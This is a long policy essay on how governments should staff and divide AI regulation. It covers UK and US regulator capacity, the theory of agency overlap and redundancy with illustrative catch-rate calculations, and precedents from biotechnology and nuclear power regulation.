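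A regulator may lack the legal authority it needs to oversee AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an example in 2025. Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, increasingly buy AI services from outside technology companies. Their federal supervisor has no authority to examine those companies. GAO had been asking Congress for years to grant that authority, which bank supervisors already have. Examiners would need a change in the law, rather than more training, to inspect these suppliers.

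Training inspectors also doesn't help in sectors that have none. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the same parliamentary inquiry in October 2025 that Britain has no regulator in many of the settings where AI matters, including recruitment, employment and large parts of the public sector. In evidence reported by Computer Weekly, he said AI is regulated "only incidentally and not well". His claim that these settings have no regulator is a little too strong if taken literally, since the ICO and the EHRC can each deal with part of a bad recruitment system. But neither agency visits employers the way a bank supervisor visits banks.

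### Should regulators share their experts?

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, recommended addressing the shortage with a shared hub that would build expertise, give advice and help regulators work together. Its researchers had interviewed regulators and found large differences in readiness. Suppose a proper test needs one person who can attack a model, another who can measure its errors across different groups and a third who can run it at scale. A small regulator with two AI cases a year can't keep these three people busy. If thirteen regulators each hired such a team, they would need 39 people from a market where many vacancies already go unfilled. A pool of perhaps 15 could handle the same cases, provided the cases did not all arrive at once.

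Several regulators might need a shared team of engineers at the same time. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview concerned banks, hospitals and power companies all at once. A shared team would have had to decide whose systems to look at first, while a regulator with its own engineers doesn't have to wait.

The other difficulty is sector knowledge, which Stephenson illustrated for the committee with an example from the UK tax authority. The authority tried to identify parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases they had not left permanently. Some had come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. An outside data scientist could have examined the matching software and found that it matched records accurately, while someone who knew how people travel to Northern Ireland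 would have been more likely to ask about those who returned by road.

So the case for pooling experts is strong for the technical test and weak for the judgement that follows. Even for the test, someone at the regulator has to tell the shared experts which failures matter. If a tester finds that an application preserves 98% of the facts in a consultation, a doctor will want to know whether the missing 2% includes the patient's allergies. Each regulator probably needs at least one or two technically competent people of its own to frame the questions and understand the answers. Pooling therefore saves less than it first appears to, though the saving is still considerable. The evidence for all this is mostly reasoning and testimony, as nobody has compared a pool with separate teams on the same cases.

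The closest thing Britain has to a pool is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in 2020 by the ICO, Ofcom, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority. Its members have set up joint teams to study subjects such as algorithmic processing and encryption. A&O Shearman's *UK AI existing regulators take the lead* describes the forum's AI and Digital Hub, which began as a twelve-month trial in April 2024. Companies could ask the hub a single question that fell within several members' remits, so a company building a financial chatbot could ask about data protection and consumer finance together. This saved companies from approaching each regulator separately, but it did not supply the regulators with testers.

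The forum's membership is a larger weakness. Its four members are among the country's better-equipped regulators, and the agencies that most need to borrow an engineer are outside it. The EHRC has worked with it on a single project, about fairness in AI. Members of the House of Lords once called the forum "a small step" and wanted an independent chair who could resolve conflicts between regulators, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. Ministers still rely on the forum. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a January written answer from the minister then responsible for AI policy, named it as the leading example of regulators working together.

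Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who has campaigned for an AI law, thinks such cooperation cannot fix the model. He writes that many regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". Ofcom can fairly answer this criticism by pointing to its 60 specialists, but the criticism is much harder to answer for an equality regulator on a frozen budget.

### The American hiring drive and its reversal

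The United States tried to add AI specialists across the federal government, mostly without a specific plan for regulators. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started an "AI talent surge", which used faster hiring procedures and existing fellowship schemes. The White House counted more than 200 hires by July 2024. That September, GAO found that agencies had carried out all of the 13 management and staffing requirements it checked from the order. These were steps such as setting up a task force and identifying recruitment priorities, so completing them did not prove that any agency could inspect an AI system.

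President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and large staff cuts followed. Recent recruits were especially vulnerable because federal employees on probation have weaker job protection, and the administration dismissed many of them that February. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which would later examine Waymo's recalls, lost recently hired specialists from its small automated-vehicle team. In March the government closed 18F, a unit that had lent software experts to other agencies. Sharing experts saves money in ordinary times, but every agency that relies on a shared unit loses that expertise when it closes.

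The administration then began hiring again. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Salaries alone would come to between $150 million and $200 million a year, far more than Britain's £10 million. But most of the work is on the government's own computer systems. The two-year term also means that someone who takes a year to learn how car recalls work has only a year left to use that knowledge.

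In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed officials to expand the scheme's recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the new duties. The American programme has offered better pay than the British one but has been far less stable. For a regulator, instability may be a worse problem than lower pay, because judging an industry's evidence takes experience of that industry as well as technical skill.

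### Where British policy stands in late 2026

In January 2026 British ministers asked 19 regulators for a new round of plans and annual progress reports. The list, in the UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), adds bodies such as the Civil Aviation Authority and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care. It omits Ofcom, the EHRC and the nuclear regulator, all of which had published plans in 2024. The 2024 request had asked regulators about the risks in their sectors and their own skills, but the two ministers' 2026 template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), opens with economic growth as "a top priority".

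The replies vary with the regulator's position. The Bank of England and its supervisory arm made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. The Office of Rail and Road plans to apply its existing safety and economic rules in a way that is compatible with AI (ORR, 2026). The data protection regulator's reply builds on its existing strategy for AI and biometrics (ICO, 2026). Annual reports could eventually show whether such plans lead to more or better inspections, if ministers ask for those numbers.

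Parliament has grown less patient with this approach. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. This went further than the regulators had wanted in February, when they favoured a coordinating body over a single powerful agency. Stephenson's first request was for enough money for existing regulators to do their work and do it together. Breeze said any coordinating body should delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Regulators have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but the boundary problem Breeze raised is real. A chatbot sold as a companion may also act as a therapist, and the two uses could belong to different agencies.

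The government promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not introduced one more than two years later (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). In September a spokesperson accepted that the existing framework might not always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The official reply to the human rights committee on November 20 nonetheless stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Two days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. Hiring more inspectors would not fill some of these gaps, such as the lack of any legal right of access to models, any duty to report incidents or any power to halt a deployment.

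On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that agreement on international principles should come before a national AI law. He hopes to secure that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a bill. Some new powers may come sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October ministers proposed a clause giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

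## What do theories of public administration predict?

Britain's dispute over whether to add a new regulator to its many existing ones is part of an older academic debate. Scholars of public administration, who study how governments organise their work, have argued since at least the 1960s about when two agencies should share one job and when one agency should have two. Most of their work predates general-purpose AI, but it still applies because it concerns how officials respond to colleagues, targets and legislators, which probably doesn't depend much on the product they regulate.

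Agencies normally share authority in the United States, where the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

### Two chances to catch a mistake

The political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, defended duplication, which is usually criticised because taxpayers pay twice when two agencies do the same job. It opens with his flight on an airliner with a damaged rudder, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this explained its reliability. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal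 number of parts" could not detect error. An agency that works alone, for example, has no other agency's findings to compare with its own.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives an example from offshore drilling. If the drilling regulator fails to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still find the problem.

Brooker (2023), who writes about computer servers, gives the standard formula from engineering: if each of N machines works with probability A, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − A)^N. Suppose, for illustration, that two agencies inspect the same AI product and each catches a given hazard 70% of the time. Both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so at least one catches it 91% of the time. A third agency would raise that to 97%.

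Brooker warns that the formula works only if the machines fail independently. Agencies that oversee AI could easily fail together, because they may both depend on the developer's own evidence or hire the same laboratory.

Now suppose both agencies use the same test, which reveals the hazard 80% of the time, and each agency acts on a bad result 87.5% of the time. Each agency alone still catches 70% of hazards (0.8 × 0.875). But together they catch only about 79%, and adding more agencies that use the same test could not raise this above 80%.

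British researchers have recommended that regulators share pools of testers. Sharing testers requires fewer scarce engineers, but every regulator will miss whatever the pool's tests miss. For the most dangerous hazards, it is probably worth paying a second team to use different methods, even if the first team is better.

### When each agency relies on the other

Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, objects to treating agencies as parts of a machine, because people in organisations react to the overlap itself. Officials might work more slowly if another agency shares their task, whereas an aircraft engine doesn't run more slowly because there is another engine on the other wing.

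*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) analyses that reaction with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In its model, a "principal", such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and decide how hard to work. Inspection takes effort, and an agency gains less from it when it expects another agency to catch the hazard, so it may do less. The legislature often can't tell which agency has slackened because, as Gersen notes, it may see only their joint success or failure. Ting found that several agencies can then do worse than one.

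In the invented example, if each agency relaxes so far that it catches only 40% of hazards, the two together catch 64%, less than the 70% that one diligent agency catches alone. If p is the share of hazards each agency catches, the pair breaks even with the single agency when 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.7, so p is about 0.45. Each agency can therefore lose about a third of its effectiveness before the pair does worse. If both rely on the shared test, the break-even point rises to about 52%.

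When two agencies have the same job, it may do less damage if one leaves the work entirely to the other than if each relies partly on the other, assuming it has looked properly. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argued in 2011 that abdication is the most common result when Congress duplicates a job. If one agency abdicates and the other knows it, the catch rate is still 70%, so the government has wasted some money on the second mandate but hasn't lost any protection.

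Ting's model also predicts that a second agency helps most when the legislature and the agencies want different things, for example when lawmakers want strict enforcement and the existing regulator is lenient. A second agency adds less if even one agency already wants roughly what the legislature wants. The legislature may not need a second agency if it can credibly threaten to take the job away from the first.

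Scholars disagree about how credible that threat is. Freeman and Rossi think governments rarely close agencies, while Gersen cites research that found governments often close or restructure them. For AI, the threat seems more credible against a small new body than against a vehicle safety regulator, whose other work the country would still need.

This argument is mathematical, so it shows that agencies can slacken, but not how often or by how much. Some theorists expect the opposite. Gersen describes models in which overlapping agencies work harder because they compete for budgets, staff or territory. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether legislators can see each agency's results separately. A legislature that wants two agencies to check the same AI model would do well to require each to record its findings before seeing the other's.

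### One agency with several jobs

Upskilling creates a different problem, because it gives AI work to agencies that are already busy. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, predicts which work they will neglect. He starts from a result in the economics of employment that if an employer rewards several tasks according to measured performance, workers put their effort into the tasks that are easiest to measure. Agencies don't earn bonuses, but Congress can punish them by cutting their budgets, reducing their jurisdiction or calling their heads to unpleasant hearings.

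An agency is most likely to neglect a goal when success is hard to measure and when pursuing it makes a more measurable goal harder to achieve. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve useful drugs quickly and keep unsafe ones off the market. The risk is much smaller when goals support each other. A vehicle inspector who looks for ways to hack a car's braking software may also find ordinary braking faults.

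Biber stresses that even honest, hard-working officials who don't serve the industry they regulate would face the same incentive to neglect some goals. His theory assumes that legislators reward what they can measure and are unsure whether the agency shares their aims. The effect may also be weaker in government than in companies, since a hearing is a much cruder incentive than a salary. His main evidence is a case study of the US Forest Service, which observers have accused of favouring timber production over its other goals. The case fits the theory well, but we can't tell from one agency how common the pattern is.

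A medicines regulator can count the products it approves and the days each approval takes, but it can't easily count the attacks it prevented by warning a developer about a flaw in a general model. If ministers judge regulators by how fast they approve products, as British ministers' emphasis on growth suggests they might, the prediction is that regulators will tend to put frontier AI work last. Training won't change that incentive. An engineer hired to examine general models could easily end up clearing the backlog of ordinary applications.

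The obvious remedy is to split the jobs between agencies, and it has some statistical support. Christopher Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes performed worse. This was largely because some agencies had to support people or firms in one programme and restrain the same ones in another. Staff in such agencies were less certain how their work related to the agency's goals.

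This finding is weaker evidence against upskilling than it first appears. A bank supervisor that starts to inspect AI loan software is still restraining banks, so the extra work needn't create a conflict. A conflict is more likely when a government also tells the regulator to help AI companies reach the market, and it could equally arise in a new AI body told both to promote and to police the country's developers. A correlation between having many programmes and performing poorly also doesn't prove that splitting an agency would improve it, because legislatures may give the hardest problems to the agencies with the most programmes.

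Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) explains why splitting an agency can backfire. US policymakers reorganised agencies after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the housing crash because they believed competing missions had undermined those agencies. In Carrigan's formal model, unclear priorities do harm performance, but when two missions depend on tasks that need coordination, separating the missions makes that coordination harder. The model also implies that coordination matters most when unclear priorities do the most damage, so the agencies that look most in need of a split may lose the most from it.

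Testing a model and regulating its uses seem to need that sort of coordination, since testers rely on sector regulators to tell them which failures matter. If different agencies do the two jobs, someone has to pass that information between them.

Lee (2019) examines the idea that each agency should keep to a core mission. The agency can apply this idea by deciding for itself what to put first, which leads to selective attention, or Congress can apply it by giving each new problem to a different agency, existing or new. Lee argues that both approaches have significant drawbacks. The choice for AI is much the same, between neglect inside an overloaded regulator and the expense of setting up another one.

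Biber also considers leaving the work with the agency that already does it and having a second agency monitor it. In his "agency as lobbyist" model, the second agency comments on decisions but can't block them. In his "agency as regulator" model, it can make binding findings, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service does when another agency's plans might harm an endangered species. Binding findings put far more pressure on the agency that makes the decision, but they can lead to a lot of litigation. A frontier testing body could play either role alongside the sector regulators.

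### Jobs that several agencies have, or none

Gersen, restating an idea from a 2007 article, uses exclusivity and completeness to describe how a legislature hands out power. Power is exclusive if only one agency holds it, and complete if it covers the whole field. When two agencies hold the same power, they overlap. Gersen calls it "underlap" when nobody has power over part of the field. Scholars have studied underlap much less than overlap.

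Gersen suggests that a legislature might leave a boundary vague on purpose. Agencies that want more jurisdiction would then build up expertise to claim it, though they might also race to be first. This depends on agencies wanting the jurisdiction, and he gives good reasons to doubt that they do. The US Environmental Protection Agency argued before the Supreme Court that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no authority over tobacco. An agency may prefer to stay out of a controversial field.

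General-purpose models look like that kind of field. If an agency reads its mandate narrowly because it doesn't want the work, hiring engineers for it may not get the work done. A legislature would have to state plainly who is responsible.

Freeman and Rossi object to the word "redundancy" because agencies in a shared field often do different things. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in US food safety, but the Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods and the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat and poultry. AI regulation is currently more like this than like two inspectors checking one rig. Hospitals, banks and carmakers have separate regulators, even if all three use the same model. The backup formula does not apply here, because each regulator sees only its own part.

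Freeman and Rossi see systemic risk in such an arrangement, meaning a danger to the whole system that no single agency has the job of managing. Their example is US financial regulation before 2010, when several federal agencies supervised different parts of the industry and some large institutions escaped regulation. A hidden flaw in a widely used AI model could pose a similar risk. Each regulator might judge the risk to its own sector tolerable, while nobody assessed what would happen if banks and hospitals failed at the same time.

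Freeman and Rossi doubt that putting everything in one agency would solve the problems of gaps and overlaps. Mergers are rare because congressional committees, officials and interest groups defend the agencies they have, and a merger may just move disputes inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security combined more than 40 agencies, yet arguments about jurisdiction over drug trafficking persisted. Gersen adds that a central decision-maker depends on subordinates for information, and they may slant it towards the decision they want.

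### Adding gaps to the sum

The backup calculation assumed that both agencies could regulate every hazard. Suppose instead that sector regulators cover 80% of AI hazards and catch 70% of those, which is 56% of all hazards. Suppose also that a central body covers every hazard but catches only 50%, perhaps because it knows less about hospitals and banks.

If the existing agencies and the central body work independently, and each stays as diligent as it would be alone, together they catch 78% of hazards. Of the 80% of hazards that both cover, they miss 15% (0.3 × 0.5) and catch 85%, or 68% of all hazards. The central body catches half of the remaining 20%, adding another 10%. The table shows the results for other values of these invented numbers.

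| Arrangement | Sector regulators' catch rate where they have a mandate | Central body's catch rate | Share of all hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators alone | 70% | none | 56% |
| Central body alone | none | 50% | 50% |
| Both, equally diligent | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| Both, but sector regulators relax | 40% | 50% | 66% |
| Both relax | 40% | 30% | 52% |
| Upskilled sector regulators alone | 90% | none | 72% |

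Upskilling existing regulators does well here, but they can catch at most 80% of hazards unless the legislature also widens their mandates. If the legislature widened the mandates to cover all hazards, and the regulators still caught 70% of the hazards they cover, they would catch 70% of all hazards without a new body.

A small change in the assumptions would erase the difference between the first two rows. If sector regulators covered 71% of hazards instead of 80%, they would do about as well as the central body. The advantage of having both holds under much larger changes, as long as the central body catches half of all hazards. In that case, the share sector regulators catch of the hazards they cover would have to fall from 70% to 15% to cancel the benefit of adding the central body. If the central body catches only 20%, a fall to 56% is enough. That could happen without the sector regulators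 reducing their effort, if the new body hired away their best engineers.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that all hazards are equally harmful. Suppose instead that each hazard in the gap would do ten times as much damage as one inside a sector. Weighted by damage, the sector regulators catch only 20% of hazards, the central body catches 50% and the two together catch 60%. Someone who thinks frontier risks are mostly speculative would use a smaller weight and could reasonably prefer the sector regulators. A good part of the disagreement about a new AI body is probably disagreement about this weight.

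This calculation leaves out false alarms. If two agencies can each halt a product, and each wrongly halts 10% of harmless ones independently of the other, together they halt 19%. Freeman and Rossi find that this problem is most severe when every agency must agree before an activity can go ahead, since each then has a veto. Overlap also costs firms money even if no agency stops them. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that more redundancy was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships. Those partnerships are very different from AI development, but AI companies could face similar costs if they had to answer the same question for two agencies.

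The right amount of overlap between regulators may differ from task to task. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue this about US pollution law in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, and say scholars of it have routinely ignored the differences between regulatory functions. In AI regulation, a second test for a dangerous ability takes some engineers' time and may reveal something the first test missed, while a second licence for the same model would add another wait and possibly contradictory conditions.

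None of the quantities in the table is known for AI. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many hazards the regulators missed, and few countries even have reliable incident reporting. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues counts legal provisions, not the share of hazards they cover. Nobody knows how much one AI regulator would relax because another was watching, or how often two teams of testers would overlook the same flaw.

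Governments could fairly cheaply give separate teams copies of a model with deliberately planted flaws and compare what each team missed. Telling only half the teams that someone else was checking the same model would also give some evidence of whether teams check less carefully when they know this. The damage from a missed frontier hazard is much harder to estimate, and this kind of experiment would not settle it.

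## How did governments assign earlier new technologies?

Earlier technologies can also provide evidence about dividing work between agencies, and some of the results are now decades old. The United States divided the regulation of genetic engineering among existing agencies, while Australia added a small regulator for it. Congress took responsibility for nuclear safety away from an agency that also promoted nuclear power. Britain created a new regulator for embryo research.

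### Genetic engineering in the United States

The first rules for genetic engineering were voluntary. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different species, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, issued its own guidelines for federally funded work. By the early 1980s developers wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors, but no unified federal framework existed to assess the danger, as Buchman and Kovak note in *A call for congressional action*.

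In the spring of 1984, a White House working group began considering how to regulate biotechnology, and it concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gives the group's reasons. Existing laws could protect the public sooner than new legislation, and a single statute looked impractical because genetic engineering produced foods, drugs, pesticides and crops that different agencies already regulated. People now make both arguments about AI.

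The framework assigned most products by their use. The FDA regulated food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated microbes that kill pests, and the Department of Agriculture regulated plants, mainly through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). If several agencies were responsible for a product, one would lead. The agencies also agreed to lend scientists to each other's reviews. Other microbes for outdoor use were harder to assign. The responsible agency depended on whether the microbe combined DNA from different genera, whether any of that DNA came from an organism that causes disease, and whether the use was agricultural.

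The framework did not bind the agencies. A federal court held in December 1986 that it was a guide for agencies developing their own policies, not a regulation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Johnson* (1986).

Coordination was the weakest part. An earlier proposal included a Biotechnology Science Board with the power to supervise the agencies and review their work. The government replaced it with a committee that would only coordinate the agencies (Hoffmann 1989). The committee's members soon disagreed over whether to exempt some organisms from regulation. When the EPA proposed new rules for microbes, other agencies on the committee asked the White House budget office to block them. The committee had no legal authority to settle the dispute. Buchman and Kovak report that the committee had stopped working by 1989, about four years after it began.

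A statute might have preserved the committee, judging by nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. A 2003 law requires the president to maintain a National Nanotechnology Coordination Office with a director and full-time staff (U.S. Code). The office organises meetings and workshops, prepares planning and budget documents and answers enquiries (National Nanotechnology Initiative's *National Nanotechnology Coordination Office (NNCO)*). The research programme it supports still spans ten agencies and has received nearly $47 billion since 2001, counting the 2026 budget request (National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget*). But the office has no regulatory power and cannot overrule the FDA or the EPA, so it could not have resolved the microbe dispute either.

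### A papaya and a mosquito

The framework has worked well for some products. In the 1990s a virus was destroying Hawaii's papaya farms, and researchers engineered a resistant tree. They applied for field trials in 1991, all three agencies reviewed the results in 1996 and 1997, and farmers could plant the tree in 1998.

The US review of an engineered mosquito went much worse. The mosquito was designed to produce only male offspring, which don't bite, so releasing it would shrink the population that spreads dengue. Its developer applied to the Department of Agriculture for field trials in 2010. The case moved to the FDA in 2011 and later to the EPA, which received its own application for trials in 2018. Brazil started its review in 2011 and approved commercial sale in 2020. The United States had still not approved commercial sale in January 2026, when the National Security Commission on Emerging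 Biotechnology's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) compared the two cases.

Congress set up that commission partly to make American biotechnology more competitive, and it picked two extreme examples. The mosquito's fifteen years also include several years of trials. Even so, eight years between the first application and the one to the agency that finally took the case is a long time to spend on jurisdiction. Each agency could tell which part of the papaya it was responsible for, but an insect released to suppress other insects could plausibly count as a pest, as an animal containing a new drug or as a pesticide, and it resembled none of the ordinary products in those categories.

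Soon after the framework appeared, Fogelman warned in a law review of overlapping jurisdictions, gaps between them and "forum shopping", in which a developer picks the agency it expects to be easiest. The overlaps and gaps remain. According to Buchman and Kovak, a single engineered farm microbe may fall under APHIS, two EPA offices and the FDA. Gene drives, which push an engineered trait through a wild population, don't clearly fit any of the old laws. The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 but kept the basic division of work.

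### When the old legal trigger stops fitting

The Department of Agriculture's part of the framework shows what can happen when an agency applies an old statute to a new technology. The department has authority over plant pests, meaning organisms that damage plants. Engineered crops came under that authority because developers in the 1980s and 1990s typically made them with DNA from plant pests, a technique that had little to do with whether a crop was dangerous. Gene editing later let developers alter a plant without any pest DNA, so a plant with a quite new trait could escape review while one with a familiar trait and a fragment of pest DNA could not.

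In 2020 the US Department of Agriculture rewrote its rules for engineered plants, basing them on the plant's properties. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, along with combinations of plant, trait and biological mechanism that it had already cleared. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) reports that reviews under the new process averaged about 41 days. Consumer groups objected that most engineered plants would escape oversight, and several organisations sued.

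On December 2, 2024, a federal judge in California struck down the whole rule for future plants, but close to 100 plants kept the exemptions they had already received. Hogan Lovells' *Federal District Judge Vacates Key Provisions of U.S. Department of Agriculture Regulations* explains that the department lost because its reasoning was inadequate, not because it lacked authority. It had not explained why the rule left out its authority over noxious weeds, and it had not addressed a conflict between its case for the conventional-breeding exemption and a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study. The judge did accept its evidence for exempting combinations it had already cleared.

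The department then had to bring back the old system, whose rules had last changed in 2005. Permits restarted in January 2025, a simpler notification process in February and petitions for deregulation in March (APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). In February 2026, APHIS presented a planned "Efficiency Rule" that would let one clearance cover later versions of the same product and reduce double review with the EPA. In May the department went further and asked the public whether its rules should distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones at all (USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026)). Meanwhile it was still clearing plants one at a time, including in a decision from October (Bergeson (2026), *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*).

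The ruling is only partly a drawback of relying on old law, because a new agency would also have had to justify its decision in court. The mismatch between pest DNA and actual risk is more clearly such a drawback, but a new statute can repeat it. Laws that define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training also base coverage on how a model is made. If developers achieve the same abilities with less computation, the threshold will miss models that it should catch.

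The framework's designers assumed that engineered products would mostly resemble older ones. For crops they seem to have been right, since the department says that decades of reviews have revealed no materially different risks. This makes the case a weak test for AI, because gaps in a regulatory system do little damage when few dangerous products pass through them.

### Australia's small regulator for the same technology

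Australia passed a single statute on gene technology, a subject American officials had thought too broad for one. Until 2001 Australia too had a voluntary system. The Gene Technology Act 2000 created a Gene Technology Regulator, a single official with independent legal powers, supported by an office inside the health department.

Australia gave its gene technology regulator the work that no existing agency covered. The country already had agencies for food, medicines, industrial chemicals and farm chemicals, and the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *How are genetically modified organisms (GMOs) regulated in Australia* (2021) states that the Gene Technology Act was meant to avoid overlapping with them. The new regulator therefore deals with the living organism. A company needs its licence to grow engineered canola in a field, but the food agency regulates oil pressed from the seeds.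 The gene technology regulator does not directly regulate products that are no longer "live and viable", according to APAARI (2017), an association of Asia-Pacific agricultural research bodies.

The two levels must consult each other. The regulator must ask the product agencies for advice on every application to release an organism into the environment, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator. A companion law amended the product agencies' statutes to make them consult the regulator and report their decisions. The regulator publishes a single record of everything that it and the agencies have approved. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Regulatory framework in Australia* describes this record as complete. American developers have been asking for a similar central record, and the national security commission proposed one in 2026.

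This regulator must refuse to license a crop if nobody can adequately manage its risks. But Parliament deliberately limited the Act to protecting health and the environment, and left out trade. When the regulator licensed engineered canola in 2003, several states banned farmers from growing it because they feared losing export markets. CropLife Australia (2026), which represents the pesticide and crop biotechnology industry, still accepts that trade lies outside the Act, though it also calls market access an unavoidable concern for its members.

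Some overlap also survived. Cotton engineered to make its own insecticide needs a licence from the regulator as a plant and approval from the farm chemicals agency as a pesticide. This is more a nuisance than a failure, because each agency knows which question it has to answer.

Of the four cases, this is probably the closest to a central body for frontier models that leaves hospitals and banks to their own regulators. The living organism corresponds roughly to the model, and the food or medicine to the application. But a seed can't reproduce once it has become oil, so the organism regulator can safely stop overseeing it. A general model's abilities carry over into every application, so a regulator of models couldn't hand over responsibility as completely. Australia was also licensing crops that farmers would grow within its borders, whereas most countries that use frontier models host none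 of the companies that make them.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power had the opposite problem. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, developed nuclear weapons, promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Containing the Atom*, a history of the period on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, states that weapons and promotion got most of the agency's attention and resources. Biber's theory of neglected goals would predict this.

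During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting too weak. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted different agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Supporters had a practical reason to agree, since an agency that seemed to be judging its own work could not reassure the public.

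President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission on October 11, 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975. Weapons and energy research went to a second agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history, follows both successors into the early 1980s, when they survived attempts to dismantle them.

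The NRC could open so quickly because the old agency's regulatory staff moved to it, and they brought their habits with them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. The inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chair more authority.

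The split did give safety officials an agency that didn't also have to promote nuclear power, and the NRC has sometimes acted against the industry's obvious interests. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. At other times it has been lenient. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection, and a few months later workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Taking promotion out of an agency's mandate doesn't stop its staff from worrying about what their decisions cost the industry.

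Critics now mostly accuse the NRC of being too cautious. It authorised no new power reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump blamed excessive caution and ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. Congress had already pressed for speed with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which also gave the NRC new tools to strengthen its workforce (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Governing Legislation*).

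The charge that the nuclear regulator causes delay is partly fair. Applicants pay for reviewers' hours, so a slow review adds fees as well as delay. But the long gap in new construction is poor evidence that the regulator was slow. After the 1970s, electricity demand grew more slowly, interest rates rose and building costs ran far over budget. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors, including many that already had permission, and for decades almost nobody applied to build another. It is hard to say how many companies didn't apply because they expected a slow review.

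The recent reforms also show that an agency can lose independence without another reorganisation. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners. When an agency's leaders know that the White House wants faster approvals, they face some of the Atomic Energy Commission's old conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

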